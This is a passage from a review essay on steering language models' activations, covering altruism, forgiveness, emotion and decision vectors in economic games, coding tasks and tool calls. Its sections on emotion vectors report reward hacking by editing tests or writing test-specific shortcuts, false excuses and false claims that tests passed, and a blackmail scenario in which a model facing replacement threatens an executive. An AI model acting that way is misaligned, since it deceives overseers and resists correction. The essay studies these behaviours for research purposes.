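Negative coefficients had weaker and less regular effects. Choices became slightly more selfish as the coefficient fell to −2, but below −2 the amounts offered in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again. Fear of rejection could explain the larger Ultimatum offers, but not the larger Dictator gifts.

At −3 the model used the word "utility" more than seven times as often as it did without steering. This made its writing more like that of a player maximising its own payoff, even though its gifts had started to grow again in this range.

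Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may have different directions in activation space, so that reversing the vector for one does not produce the other. Asymmetric effects are common in steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models were easier to steer one way than the other and some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. A vector made for selfishness can work, however. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for Llama 3 8B and tested it on choices between two ways of splitting money. The estimated weight of self-interest in those choices rose from 0.557 to 0.880.

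That result is compatible with separate directions but doesn't establish them. Wang and colleagues also subtracted one set of texts from its opposite. If the opposite of their self-interested texts was altruistic, their vector could be little more than an altruism vector with its sign reversed. Settling this would require building both vectors in the same model, measuring the angle between them, and steering with each in both directions.

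A simpler explanation for a weak effect could be a low starting point, since a model that gives only $15 can cut its gift by at most $15 but can raise it by $85. This would not explain why gifts grow, however, and a low starting point does not always prevent a fall. The vector that Zhang and colleagues built from generous and selfish players in the Dictator Game cut Llama's already small Trust Game investments to almost nothing.

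Another possible explanation lies in how the vector was made. Write *P* for the average activation of the altruistic answers, *N* for that of the self-interested ones, and *B* for that of the unsteered model. The vector is *x* = *P* − *N*. Qwen's ordinary answers resembled its self-interested ones, so suppose that *B* is about equal to *N*. Then

*B* + *x* ≈ *P*, but *B* − *x* ≈ 2*N* − *P*

On a line with *N* at 0 and *P* at 10, a coefficient of 1 moves the model to 10, where the altruistic answers are, and a coefficient of −1 moves it to −10, where no answers were recorded. The data give no reason to think that −10 means "more selfish", so erratic behaviour there would not be surprising. This explanation is inferred from the construction, and Sun and Zhang did not test it. It is also incomplete, because the gifts still rose at a coefficient of 3, which moves the model to 30, even further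 outside the recorded range.

The rise in offers at coefficients below −2 may also be partly due to noise or damage to the model. Sun and Zhang say only that they sampled "multiple completions" for each game and coefficient. They also report no runs with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much any strong disturbance changes the offers.

### Very strong steering and the Apology Game

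At large steering coefficients in either direction, the model's answers became less varied and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its language became grandiose, particularly under strong positive steering. Sun and Zhang also found that the stated reasoning sometimes did not match the final choice, but they do not report how often.

Their coherence score could easily have missed such mismatches. A language model rated coherence from 0 to 100 and was told not to judge whether an answer was "correct or logical". An answer that argued for keeping everything and then gave away $60 could score well if it was clear and on topic. A high score therefore shows that the steered model still writes sensible sentences, but not that its choice still follows from its reasons.

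Because of this degradation, Sun and Zhang base most of their analysis on coefficients between −3 and 3. However, one of their examples of the model's words changing more than its actions uses a coefficient outside that range. In the Apology Game, the altruism rating tripled between coefficients 0 and 5, while the payment rose by only 50%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the rise in the rating may come from the grandiose language that appears at such strengths. The payment was also capped at $100, so it could not have tripled if the unsteered model already paid more than a third of that.

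The game itself may matter too, because paying for damage one has caused is closer to settling a debt than to altruism. A judge could reasonably give an ordinary payment a low altruism score. If steering led the model to describe the same payment as an act of care, the score would rise a great deal with no change in the money. Both measures rose, so the movement part of trait agreement holds. But we can't tell whether they rose to a similar degree, because nobody has established how many rating points correspond to a dollar.

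### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

The second trait was forgiveness. Sun and Zhang described forgiving responses as ones that give second chances, move past previous wrongs and show willingness "to restore trust after it has been broken". They built the vector the same way and tested it in eight vignettes, with coefficients from −3 to 3.

| Vignette | History in the prompt | Decision | Choices under stronger positive steering |
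|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, broken | The partner returned nothing and did not apologise | Dollars to invest | Less forgiving |
| Trust, apologised | The partner returned nothing but apologised | Dollars to invest | Less forgiving |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, broken | The other player cooperated for three rounds, then defected | Cooperate or defect | No reversal reported |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, apologised | The other player defected earlier and apologised | Cooperate or defect | No reversal reported |
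| Prisoner's Dilemma, signal | The other player defected earlier, then cooperated twice | Cooperate or defect | No reversal reported |
| Costly punishment | The other player took $15 more than an equal share | Whether to pay $5 to make them lose $15 | Less forgiving |
| Partner choice | One candidate was fair in 8 of 10 games with others, the other in 2 of 10 | Which partner to choose and how much to invest | Less forgiving |
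| Allocation | One partner used to return half of the tripled sum, the other nothing | How to divide $100 between them | No reversal reported |

Positive steering raised the judge's forgiveness rating in every game. In the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rating rose quickly and then levelled off, while in the partner games it rose mostly at the larger coefficients. Negative steering again had irregular effects. It strongly affected ratings in the Trust Game, barely changed them in the partner games, and made the answers sound more forgiving in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

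Surprisingly, in four of the eight vignettes, the model acted less forgivingly as its answers were rated more forgiving. Trait agreement therefore fails even its easier test in these vignettes, whereas in the Apology Game the rating and the money at least rose together.

### The $30 transfer

Sun and Zhang read the Trust Game answers to understand the result. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point out how much it could gain by investing. Under strong forgiveness steering, it wrote more often about "rebuilding confidence", and recommended a smaller transfer of around $30 as a measured way to show trust without unnecessary risk. The judge rated this text highly forgiving.

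The argument is a reasonable one. If the model sends *s* dollars and the partner returns a share *r* of the tripled amount, the model ends with

100 − *s* + 3*rs* = 100 + *s*(3*r* − 1)

The model profits only if *r* is more than one third. This partner returned nothing last time, and if that happens again the model loses everything it sends. Someone who wants to give the partner another chance without risking too much could well send $30. The same reasons would support $20 or $40, but not $0 or $90, so the choice follows from the stated reasons by the usual loose standard. Say-do agreement also seems to hold, since the model recommends a small transfer and makes one.

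Rebuilding trust in small steps makes sense if more rounds will follow, but Sun and Zhang describe all their games as one-shot, and the prompts supply a history without promising another round. This makes the premise questionable, but it doesn't affect whether the amount follows from the argument, since entailment takes the stated reasons as true. The model may have justified its choice by appealing to future rounds that the game does not have.

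The model's argument fits its choice, so the mismatch is between the judge's rating and the amount of money sent. The judge rates each answer separately, without seeing the larger sum that the unsteered model would have sent. Without that comparison, sending $30 to someone who kept everything last time looks forgiving. A judge could therefore rate every answer sensibly and still produce averages that give the wrong direction for the change in behaviour. Sun and Zhang say that in such cases the rhetoric convinces the judge without much change in behaviour. That is a little harsh for the $30 case, because the text openly recommends caution.

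Steering towards forgiveness made the model more cautious, possibly because the vector makes the original offence more prominent. The vector was built using instructions to give answers about restoring broken trust, and a text about restoring trust has to mention that someone broke it. The unsteered model, which focused on the partner's troubles and the possible profit, could leave the betrayal out. This explanation is speculation, but it can be tested. If it is right, the forgiveness vector should reduce investments much less when the prompt mentions no betrayal.

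### Whether the money measures forgiveness

The reversals look less dramatic because dollars are a poor measure of forgiveness in some of these games. The amount sent in a Trust Game can reflect kindness as well as trust. *Trust Games and Beyond* points out that an investor who only wants to maximize the players' total may also send money without expecting any back.

Researchers who study people sometimes deal with this by subtraction. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* subtracts what a person gives in the Dictator Game from what the same person sends in the Trust Game, and treats the remainder as a strategic investment in the partner. Suppose an unsteered model sends $50 in the Trust Game and gives $15 in the Dictator Game, leaving $35 as the measure of trust. After steering, it sends $30 and gives $30, leaving nothing. Its generosity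 has doubled and its trust has disappeared, but the Trust Game transfers alone show only a $20 drop. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness tests did not include a plain Dictator Game, so this subtraction can't be done with their results.

Sun and Zhang's description of forgiveness, which is the basis for the vector, explicitly includes willingness to restore trust, so by their definition a smaller investment counts against forgiveness. But forgiveness does not obviously require trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, the more common view among philosophers is that a victim can forgive without reconciling. Someone could then forgive a dangerous repeat offender and still keep away. On that view, a model could consistently forgive its partner and invest less.

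Of the four reversals, the one in the partner choice game is the weakest evidence. The candidates' records come from games with other players, so neither has wronged the model. Many philosophers hold that only the victim can forgive, and on that view the model has nothing to forgive. It is also sensible to prefer a partner who was fair in 8 of 10 games to one who was fair in 2.

The costly punishment result is much harder to explain away. Punishing costs the model $5 and earns it nothing, so caution about money and a forgiving attitude are both reasons not to punish. Yet the model's choices became less forgiving as the coefficient rose. Many philosophers think one can forgive an offender and still punish them, so these choices do not strictly contradict the model's words. But neither profit nor fear of another loss can explain the choices. Sun and Zhang analyse the model's reasoning only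 for the Trust Game, and its reasoning about punishment would be at least as interesting.

People show a related split between stated forgiveness and generosity. In *Do actions speak louder than words?* (Carlisle, Tsang and colleagues, 2012), students received only 2 of 10 raffle tickets, and most believed another student had kept the other 8. In the next round they received 9 tickets, either as compensation from that student or by chance, and some also got a note of apology. Each participant then divided 10 more tickets between themselves and the other student, and rated how much a wish to express forgiveness had motivated the division, which is close to stating a reason for the choice.

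Compensation raised the number of tickets that people shared from 4.18 to 5.63 but had no significant effect on the forgiveness rating. An apology raised the rating from 2.42 to 4.34 on a 7-point scale but had no significant effect on the tickets. The two measures were still moderately correlated, at 0.40. So one influence can change what people say about their motives while another changes what they give, and a similar gap in a language model is not necessarily a side effect of steering its activations. Unlike Sun and Zhang, however, Carlisle and colleagues did not find the two measures moving in opposite directions.

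### Expectations of the other player

How much a player invests in a partner depends on the player's own kindness and on what they expect the partner to do. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for these expectations. For expected altruism, they instructed the model to assume either that people are generous even when it leaves them worse off or that people put themselves first. They built the vector for expected forgiveness in the same way. They then reversed the roles in the games, so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it or whether that player would forgive it.

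Steering with the expectation vectors shifted these predictions in the intended direction, and by more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own conduct and its expectations of others in partly distinct ways. If so, a researcher could make a model more generous without making it trust others too readily.

The paper's comparison shows that expectation vectors are better at changing predictions. It does not test whether they are worse at changing the model's own gifts, which would also be needed to show that the two are separable. Expectation vectors may also do better on a prediction task simply because they came from similar text, since instructions about how others will behave produce text full of predictions.

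The distinction could still help explain the $30 case. In the Trust Game formula, *r* is the share the model expects its partner to return. A forgiveness vector could soften the model's attitude toward the partner but leave *r* unchanged, or even lower *r* by drawing attention to the earlier betrayal. The model would then write warmly and invest little, without contradiction. A simple test would be to ask the steered model, in the same situation, how much it expects to get back.

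### One model, one judge and a vector chosen by its words

All of these results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters, and other models may respond differently. *Social Priors* (2026) steered the larger Qwen3-32B along emotion directions. The amounts transferred changed by at most $0.13, even over a steering range four times the ordinary gap between the paper's prosocial and antisocial versions of the model. These directions came from text labelled by emotion and were not built for altruism, so the result does not contradict Sun and Zhang. It does show that a direction plausibly connected with kindness can have almost no effect on how much money a model transfers.

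The games also differ from most situations in which cooperation matters. The players are anonymous and have no reputation to protect, and even in the vignettes with a history, the model only reads about the earlier rounds. Sun and Zhang name repeated play as an obvious next step. It would be especially informative for forgiveness, because a model that sends $30 to rebuild trust would have to choose how much to send after the partner returns a fair share. If it sent more in later rounds, that would suggest that the small steps in its stated reasons describe a real strategy.

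GPT-4.1-mini filtered the answers used to build the vectors, rated the steered answers, and extracted the choices. Extracting choices is a fairly simple reading task, but any bias in the ratings could affect both the vector and its test. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this circularity, and "How to test agreement in a steered model" covers the remedies.

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b score the same steered answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the two judges produced similar curves for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to fully explain why ratings rise with steering. But both judges are OpenAI models, and the comparison did not include altruism or forgiveness. Two judges could also agree on how forgiving a text sounds without either score reflecting that the transfers are shrinking.

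Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector may also capture talking about forgiveness better than acting on it, though this is an inference from the design that they do not test. Their method selected answers by how strongly the text expressed the trait, without using any actual choices about money, and the instructions mostly told the model what to emphasise and recommend. The judge would then give the steered model high scores for the same quality it had used to select the answers. The altruism results limit this explanation, because a vector built by the same procedure raised the average Dictator gift from $15 to $55. Perhaps the traits differ because advice to put others first translates easily into a larger gift, whereas advice to rebuild trust leaves open how much to risk on someone who has just broken it.

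## Choices that change without the wording, and wording that changes without the choice

When Sun and Zhang steered Qwen towards forgiveness, its text and its choices moved in opposite directions in half of the vignettes. In other experiments, one changed and the other barely did. In the best-known example of a choice changing with little trace in the text, Anthropic steered its production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors. Most examples of the opposite, where a model describes itself differently but acts much as before, come from research on personality.

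### Emotion vectors made from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. The vector for an emotion is

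*v*(emotion) = (mean activation of its stories) − (mean activation across all the emotions)

Unlike the altruism vector, this one does not come from a pair of opposites, so adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" are different interventions, even though the emotions are related.

The researchers also removed from each vector the main ways in which activations vary across emotionally neutral transcripts, so that it would carry less information about ordinary differences in wording. To check the vectors, they gave the model messages from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol, and changed only the number in the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the activations moved towards "afraid" and away from "calm", so the vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words.

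### Coding tasks that no honest program can pass

The researchers then gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass legitimately. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes one of them. The model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first attempt is correct but too slow. It then writes a shortcut that relies on a mathematical property shared by every list in the tests. The shortcut passes the tests but does not work for lists in general. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

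In this example the activations moved further towards "desperate" after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell back once the shortcut had passed. Steering showed that the connection is causal. Across similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less often.

Subtracting "calm" raised cheating and made the text visibly emotional. The model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?", and celebrated when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed methodical, with no visible emotion.

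A second experiment used an earlier, unreleased version of the model, which played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of runs. The "desperate" vector raised the rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. As before, subtracting "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters. Moderate steering with "anger" also raised the rate. At high strength, however, the model lost its leverage by revealing the affair to the whole company, which a researcher counting only blackmail could mistake for an improvement.

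### A composed tone is not a false reason

The composed transcripts show that a reader cannot rely on emotional language to detect this kind of steering, but not that the model gave false reasons. Suppose it writes that the correct function is too slow, that all the test lists have a certain property, and that a formula based on this property will pass. Each statement is true, the shortcut follows from them if the aim is to pass the tests, and they may well be what led the model to that particular shortcut. Entailment and say-do agreement hold, but trait agreement fails if one expects desperation to show in the text as well as in the act.

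Such an explanation leaves out why the model was willing to cheat, when without the vector it might have reported that the task was impossible. But the reasoning would count as confabulation only if the model also said something untrue, such as that the user had allowed shortcuts. The section "Invented reasons for decisions that steering has flipped" covers such cases. Searching transcripts for signs of distress would miss a run in which the model cheats calmly, but checking whether the model describes its shortcut as a shortcut might catch it.

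The name of the vector also affects how strange the result looks. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that a method based on stories cannot separate an emotion from the situations that people describe in emotional terms, and on this view it calls the vectors a proxy. A desperate character in a story has usually run out of options. If the vector mainly represents having run out of options, we would expect it to produce a calm search for a way around the tests, and the text would not be hiding anything.

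### The same excuse at different rates of cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, built a vector that represents a situation more than a feeling. They had Qwen3.6-27B write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and told it never to state how the task was going or use emotional words. None of the stories involved cheating. They call the difference between the two sets "task badness". This vector makes words about attempts and inability more likely, whereas their desperation vector favours words such as "despair" and "panic".

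The researchers tested the task-badness vector on coding tasks with contradictory tests. The model should report the contradiction, but it often cheats by editing the tests. On one task, it cheated in 97% of unsteered runs. Subtracting the vector with a coefficient of −0.25, a quarter of the typical length of an activation, lowered the rate to 39%. Subtracting the desperation vector at the same strength reduced cheating less, which fits the view that the situation matters more than the emotion. But the evidence is mixed. When the researchers split task badness into components, the mood component had the strongest effect on its own. On a second task, adding the task-badness vector with a coefficient of +0.25 raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

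Within this range of coefficients, the model always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but steering changed how long it tried honest fixes before giving up. When it did edit a test, it offered the same kind of excuse under positive and negative steering, for example that the test "contains a typo". The excuse has some basis, since the tests do contradict each other, but it cannot explain why the model cheats much more often at one coefficient than at another. This is a clearer example of a choice changing without its stated reason than the composed transcripts from Claude, because it compares the content of the reasons rather than their tone.

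The rest of the text did change somewhat. Under positive steering, the model wrote more about frustration and failure, for instance that it had been "going in circles". This would give some warning to someone who read the full transcript, but not to someone who read only the final excuse.

Stronger negative steering changed the text much more:

| Coefficient | Runs in which the model cheated | Replies after a failed test that point out the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
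|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.5 the cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly wrote that the test had passed, even directly after a message that it had failed. This setting would be the best if judged by cheating alone. All these pushes are also large compared with changes that occur without steering. Task badness rises by only about a tenth of the +0.25 push before an unsteered model cheats.

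### Gifts with no explanation attached

Qwen and Claude wrote at length before they acted, so the vector could have changed their choices partly through small changes in what they wrote. This was impossible in Zhang and colleagues' altruism experiments, because their prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to output only a whole number, the amount it would give to the other player, and they read the choice from the model's next-token probabilities. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and used them to compute a weighted average of the amounts. If "50" had a probability of 0.6, "0" had 0.2 and the other tokens were not numbers, the gift would be (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = $37.50.

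To find out what inside the model affects how much it gives, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers compared two prompts that differed in one word: the model gave away 49.1% of the money with "generous" and 22.1% with "selfish". They selected 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the two prompts across changes in wording and in the sum at stake.

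They then labelled each feature by the words it makes more likely, such as "split", "equal", "zero" and "minimal" for strategy features and "hate", "sad" and "fun" for sentiment features. To test the features' effects, they kept the prompt fixed and replaced the values of some features with the values those features had under the other prompt. Replacing the strategy features changed the gifts substantially, while replacing the sentiment features had little effect.

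This suggests how steering could change a model's wording without changing how much it gives, or the reverse. A trait direction may contain one part that affects how warm the text sounds and another that affects the amount given. Two vectors for altruism could then have the same effect on tone but very different effects on gifts. The experiment can't confirm this, because the model wrote no text whose tone the sentiment features could have changed.

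The labels also need care, because the list of strategy words includes "0", "50" and "half". When the answer is a number, a feature that favours "50" can raise the gift by making that answer more likely, without any consideration of fairness. Such a feature is closer to a decision direction than to a reason. Features that matched both the strategy and sentiment lists counted as strategy, which may have moved some mixed features out of the sentiment group.

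Zhang and colleagues used three placebo questions to check whether their steering vector, which combined several hundred of the selected features, simply shifted numbers. The questions were short puzzles, such as how much a ball costs if it and a bat cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. The vector barely changed the answers, though it had sharply changed investments in the Trust Game, so it does not push all numerical answers up or down. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which steering may shift less easily than the size of a gift, where many amounts are acceptable. A harder test would ask for an amount between 0 and 100 that affects nobody else. The researchers did steer the model while it divided $100 between a safe and a risky asset, but they were testing whether the vector extends to attitudes to risk, so a shift would not have counted against it.

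In the Ultimatum Game, steering towards generosity also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept. A player who cared only about the other's income would accept any offer, so this result suggests that the vector encodes a preference for equal shares. The words "split" and "equal" also fit that preference.

Steering can therefore change a choice without first changing any stated reason. It may or may not do so in a model that reasons before it chooses.

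### Moves and one-word messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Other studies of steered players also measure mainly the moves, not the reasons. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, along the Big Five traits and had it play ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told it to reason before each move but measured only its moves and, in one version, a one-word message to the other player.

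Steering towards agreeableness made the model much more cooperative. When the other player cooperated after a defection, the unsteered model typically never cooperated in return, while the steered model did so 75% of the time. The median rate of cooperation with an opponent that always defected rose from 0 to 44%, so the model also became easier to exploit.

Ong and colleagues measured say-do agreement by counting how often the model's move differed from the "cooperate" or "defect" it had announced before the round. The median mismatch rate was 0.70 without steering. Steering for agreeableness lowered it to 0.00 against one type of opponent and 0.10 against another. They interpret this as greater honesty, but the rate could fall without any change in what the model says. For example, if the unsteered model always announces "cooperate" but defects in seven rounds out of ten, steering it to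 cooperate every time would lower the rate from 0.70 to 0 without changing the announcements. Reporting the announcements and moves separately would show which of them changed.

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, measured models' choices without examining any text they wrote. He gave small models each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds and read the probabilities of the two words that stood for cooperating and defecting. In Gemma-2B, the average probability of defection was 22% after adding a feature associated with "sacrifice" and 69% after subtracting it. In Llama 3 8B, it was 47% after adding a feature for good and bad faith and 75% after subtracting it. The Llama model defected about 70% of the time without steering, so most of the effect came from adding the feature.

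A feature for "trust", which one would expect to matter in this game, gave 47% and 50%. Chojnacki notes that it was not already active on the game's prompt. Features for the two answer words, "green" and "blue", also changed the choice strongly. A feature's name therefore does not reliably predict its effect on decisions, and a large effect does not show that the feature represents a reason for the decision.

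### Self-descriptions that change alone

The first evidence of the opposite mismatch, where the wording changes but the choice doesn't, came from prompting. In *The Personality Illusion*, researchers told 12 models in three different ways to adopt an agreeable persona. To test for sycophancy, they asked each model about a moral dilemma, then repeated the question with a user's opposing opinion and checked whether the answer changed. The models also filled in personality questionnaires.

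They then tested how well each result indicated whether the persona was present. A self-rated agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by roughly 37 to 81 (coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4). For sycophancy, the same increase multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.4 (coefficients of −0.05 to 0.32). The pattern was the same for a persona of strong self-control, which was clear from self-ratings but not from behaviour in a card game with a risk of loss.

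Part of the gap may come from which behaviour was tested. People who score high on agreeableness tend to conform more, but a model can play a kind and considerate character without giving up its view on a moral question. Model size may also matter. In a separate comparison without personas, the researchers checked whether self-rated traits predicted behaviour in the direction found in people. Most models scored near chance (50%), but one of the larger ones, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, reached 82%. Nearly all the steering evidence comes from much smaller models.

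### From persona prompts to vectors

A persona prompt and a steering vector can target the same trait, but only the prompt adds text to the model's input. A description such as "kind and cooperative" closely resembles the items on a questionnaire and has little in common with the rules of a card game, so it could easily change the model's questionnaire answers without changing how it plays the game.

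Steering and prompting can also compete. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that steering along Big Five directions changed which self-description a model picked from several options. When the prompt also described a character, that description dominated the model's behaviour. So a weak effect from one method does not imply a weak effect from the other.

Kocielnik and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the persona study, removed this uncertainty for risk-taking by using steering, and they still found the split. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers changed questionnaire answers but not play, even at eight times the usual coefficient. The methods ranked in a broadly similar order when the researchers used prompts instead of vectors, so at least for this trait, the earlier result was not an artifact of prompting.

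But a steering vector, unlike a persona prompt, can be built from the model's own choices. Kocielnik and colleagues sorted versions of the card game by how many cards the model was inclined to turn over, then subtracted the mean activation for the cautious cases from the mean for the bold ones. The resulting vectors changed play in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, with a median effect 42 times the ordinary spread in the effects of random vectors. Their effect on the questionnaires was mostly no larger than that of a random vector.

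Since the two kinds of vector point in nearly unrelated directions, one can mix them. If *B* is a unit vector that changes behaviour and *S* one that changes self-report, the mixture is

*v* = (1 − *β*) · *B* + *s* · *β* · *S*, rescaled to length 1

where *β* sets the share of *S*, and *s* is either 1 or −1. With *β* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a positive push should make the model both take more risks and describe itself as bolder. With *s* = −1 it should take more risks and describe itself as more cautious. Mixtures of the first kind moved both outputs together in 91% of cases. Mixtures of the second kind moved them apart in 77% of cases, and in 69% to 89% for each of the four models. Someone with access to a model's activations could thus make it report caution while it gambles.

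In these experiments the questions and the games came in separate prompts, so the model never saw its own self-description when it chose. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's stated intentions substantially predicted its behaviour when they were still in its context during the task. This may reflect a stable disposition, or merely a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. Either way, when a model writes out its reasoning just before it chooses, that reasoning is also in its context, so the results from separate prompts probably exaggerate how easily reasons and choices can differ within a single answer.

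### The source of the vector

Which output a vector changes depends most clearly on the material researchers build it from. In the risk study, vectors built from descriptions of people changed the model's self-description, while those built from the model's own choices changed its choices. Vectors built from instructions about the game, such as to flip as many cards as possible, changed both. But after the researchers removed components for surface cues, mainly those for large and small quantities, only 32% of the instruction vectors' effect on behaviour remained. These vectors evidently represented large quantities as well as risk-taking.

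The vectors from the model's own choices are similarly limited, since only 7% of their effect carried over from one game to the other. They work more like directions for decisions in a particular game than like a general taste for risk. Zhang and colleagues' generosity vector carried over better, from the Dictator Game to several others, perhaps because all of these games involve sharing money with someone.

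Sun and Zhang's altruism vector is an exception. They built it from written advice, much as one would build a vector from descriptions of a person, yet it raised gifts considerably. This may be because advice to put others first is more closely related to a decision about giving than a description of a thrill-seeker is to a card game. Their way of measuring the choice may also explain the result. Their model could write reasons in the same answer, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities of a single answer, before the model had written anything. A vector that mainly affects text can change a choice if the model first writes an argument and then follows it. This explanation would reconcile the results, but nobody has tested it on the two sets of vectors.

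### Layers and tokens

The evidence on layers is weaker. Kocielnik and colleagues steered the same layers for both outputs, so a difference in layers cannot explain why the two responded differently. In the altruism study, the features that most affected gifts were also active in problems that need several steps of reasoning, and were most common in layers 21 to 26 of 32. Setting these features to their values under the selfish prompt cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to features active in quick judgements, most common in layers 13 to 20, cut it by only 1.0 point. But the two groups of features differ in content as well as depth, so the larger effect may not be due to the later layers.

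Sofroniew and colleagues give a reason to expect the effect of steering to depend on the layer. They compared prompts that described a marriage as going well or badly and then continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. On the shared words, the early layers differed very little between prompts, while the late layers still reflected the difference in mood. The same steering might therefore affect how the model reads a phrase if applied in early layers, and what it is about to write if applied in late layers.

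Steering only some tokens can separate a model's choices from its wording more directly. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities it preferred and compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They steered only the tokens that named certain activities, so the vectors changed how the model evaluated an activity without acting directly on the words of its reply. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, these shifts would turn an even choice between two activities into a 77% or a 15% chance of picking the steered one.

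Most studies in which the model both reasons and acts do not steer the two separately. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, for example, steered every token in the model's own turns, including its reasoning, its excuses and its edits to the tests. Steering only while the model writes its reasons, or only when it commits to an action, would show which part of the steering changes the decision.

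## Invented reasons for decisions that steering has flipped

An altruism vector pushes a model towards a larger gift and also makes it write about kindness, which is a reason to give. Two studies from 2026 instead steered models along decision directions, which separate cases by the answer the model will give or the action it will take. Steering a model towards "yes" in this way doesn't supply any argument that "yes" is correct, so a model that reasons before it answers has to find its reasons elsewhere, and in both studies models often made them up.

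### A push towards an action without a motive

Tool calls show how little a decision direction needs to contain. In many open models, a call starts with a special marker, so the decision to use a tool is visible in the first token of the reply. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, they subtracted the mean activation for requests that led to text replies from the mean for requests that led to tool calls.

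Adding this vector at a single position, the last token of the prompt, turned every held-out text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it stopped every call. In much longer conversations with many tools, adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length produced none. The model wrote nothing before these calls, so they did not depend on a stated reason.

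The obvious reason for a model to call a tool is that it cannot answer reliably without one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on a model's activations to predict whether it needed a tool (it had failed at least once in ten attempts without it) and another to predict whether it called one. In the late layers, the two probes' directions were nearly unrelated. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions. In two 8-billion-parameter models, steering along the calling direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions. Researchers can apparently make a model call a tool without adding the signal that it needs one.

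The model's knowledge can still affect which decisions steering flips. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found that steering Qwen3-4B towards tool use added searches mainly on questions about obscure subjects, which the model tended to get wrong from memory. So there may be good reasons for some flipped decisions, even though the steering vector did not supply those reasons.

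### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues studied what models write after this kind of steering. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits clues about the order of some objects, whether an action is socially appropriate, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

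For each model and task, they built the pre-reasoning probe described earlier, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning.

| Task | Probe score, range over five models | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Social appropriateness | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
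| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

Logical deduction is the exception, which Cox and colleagues explain by when the model works out its answer. To tell whether the black book is leftmost on a shelf, a model has to combine several clues, and it can do this step by step as it writes. Checking whether a sentence mentions an iPhone at Iwo Jima doesn't require this. If the model reaches the answer to a deduction problem only during the reasoning, the activations before the reasoning cannot contain it.

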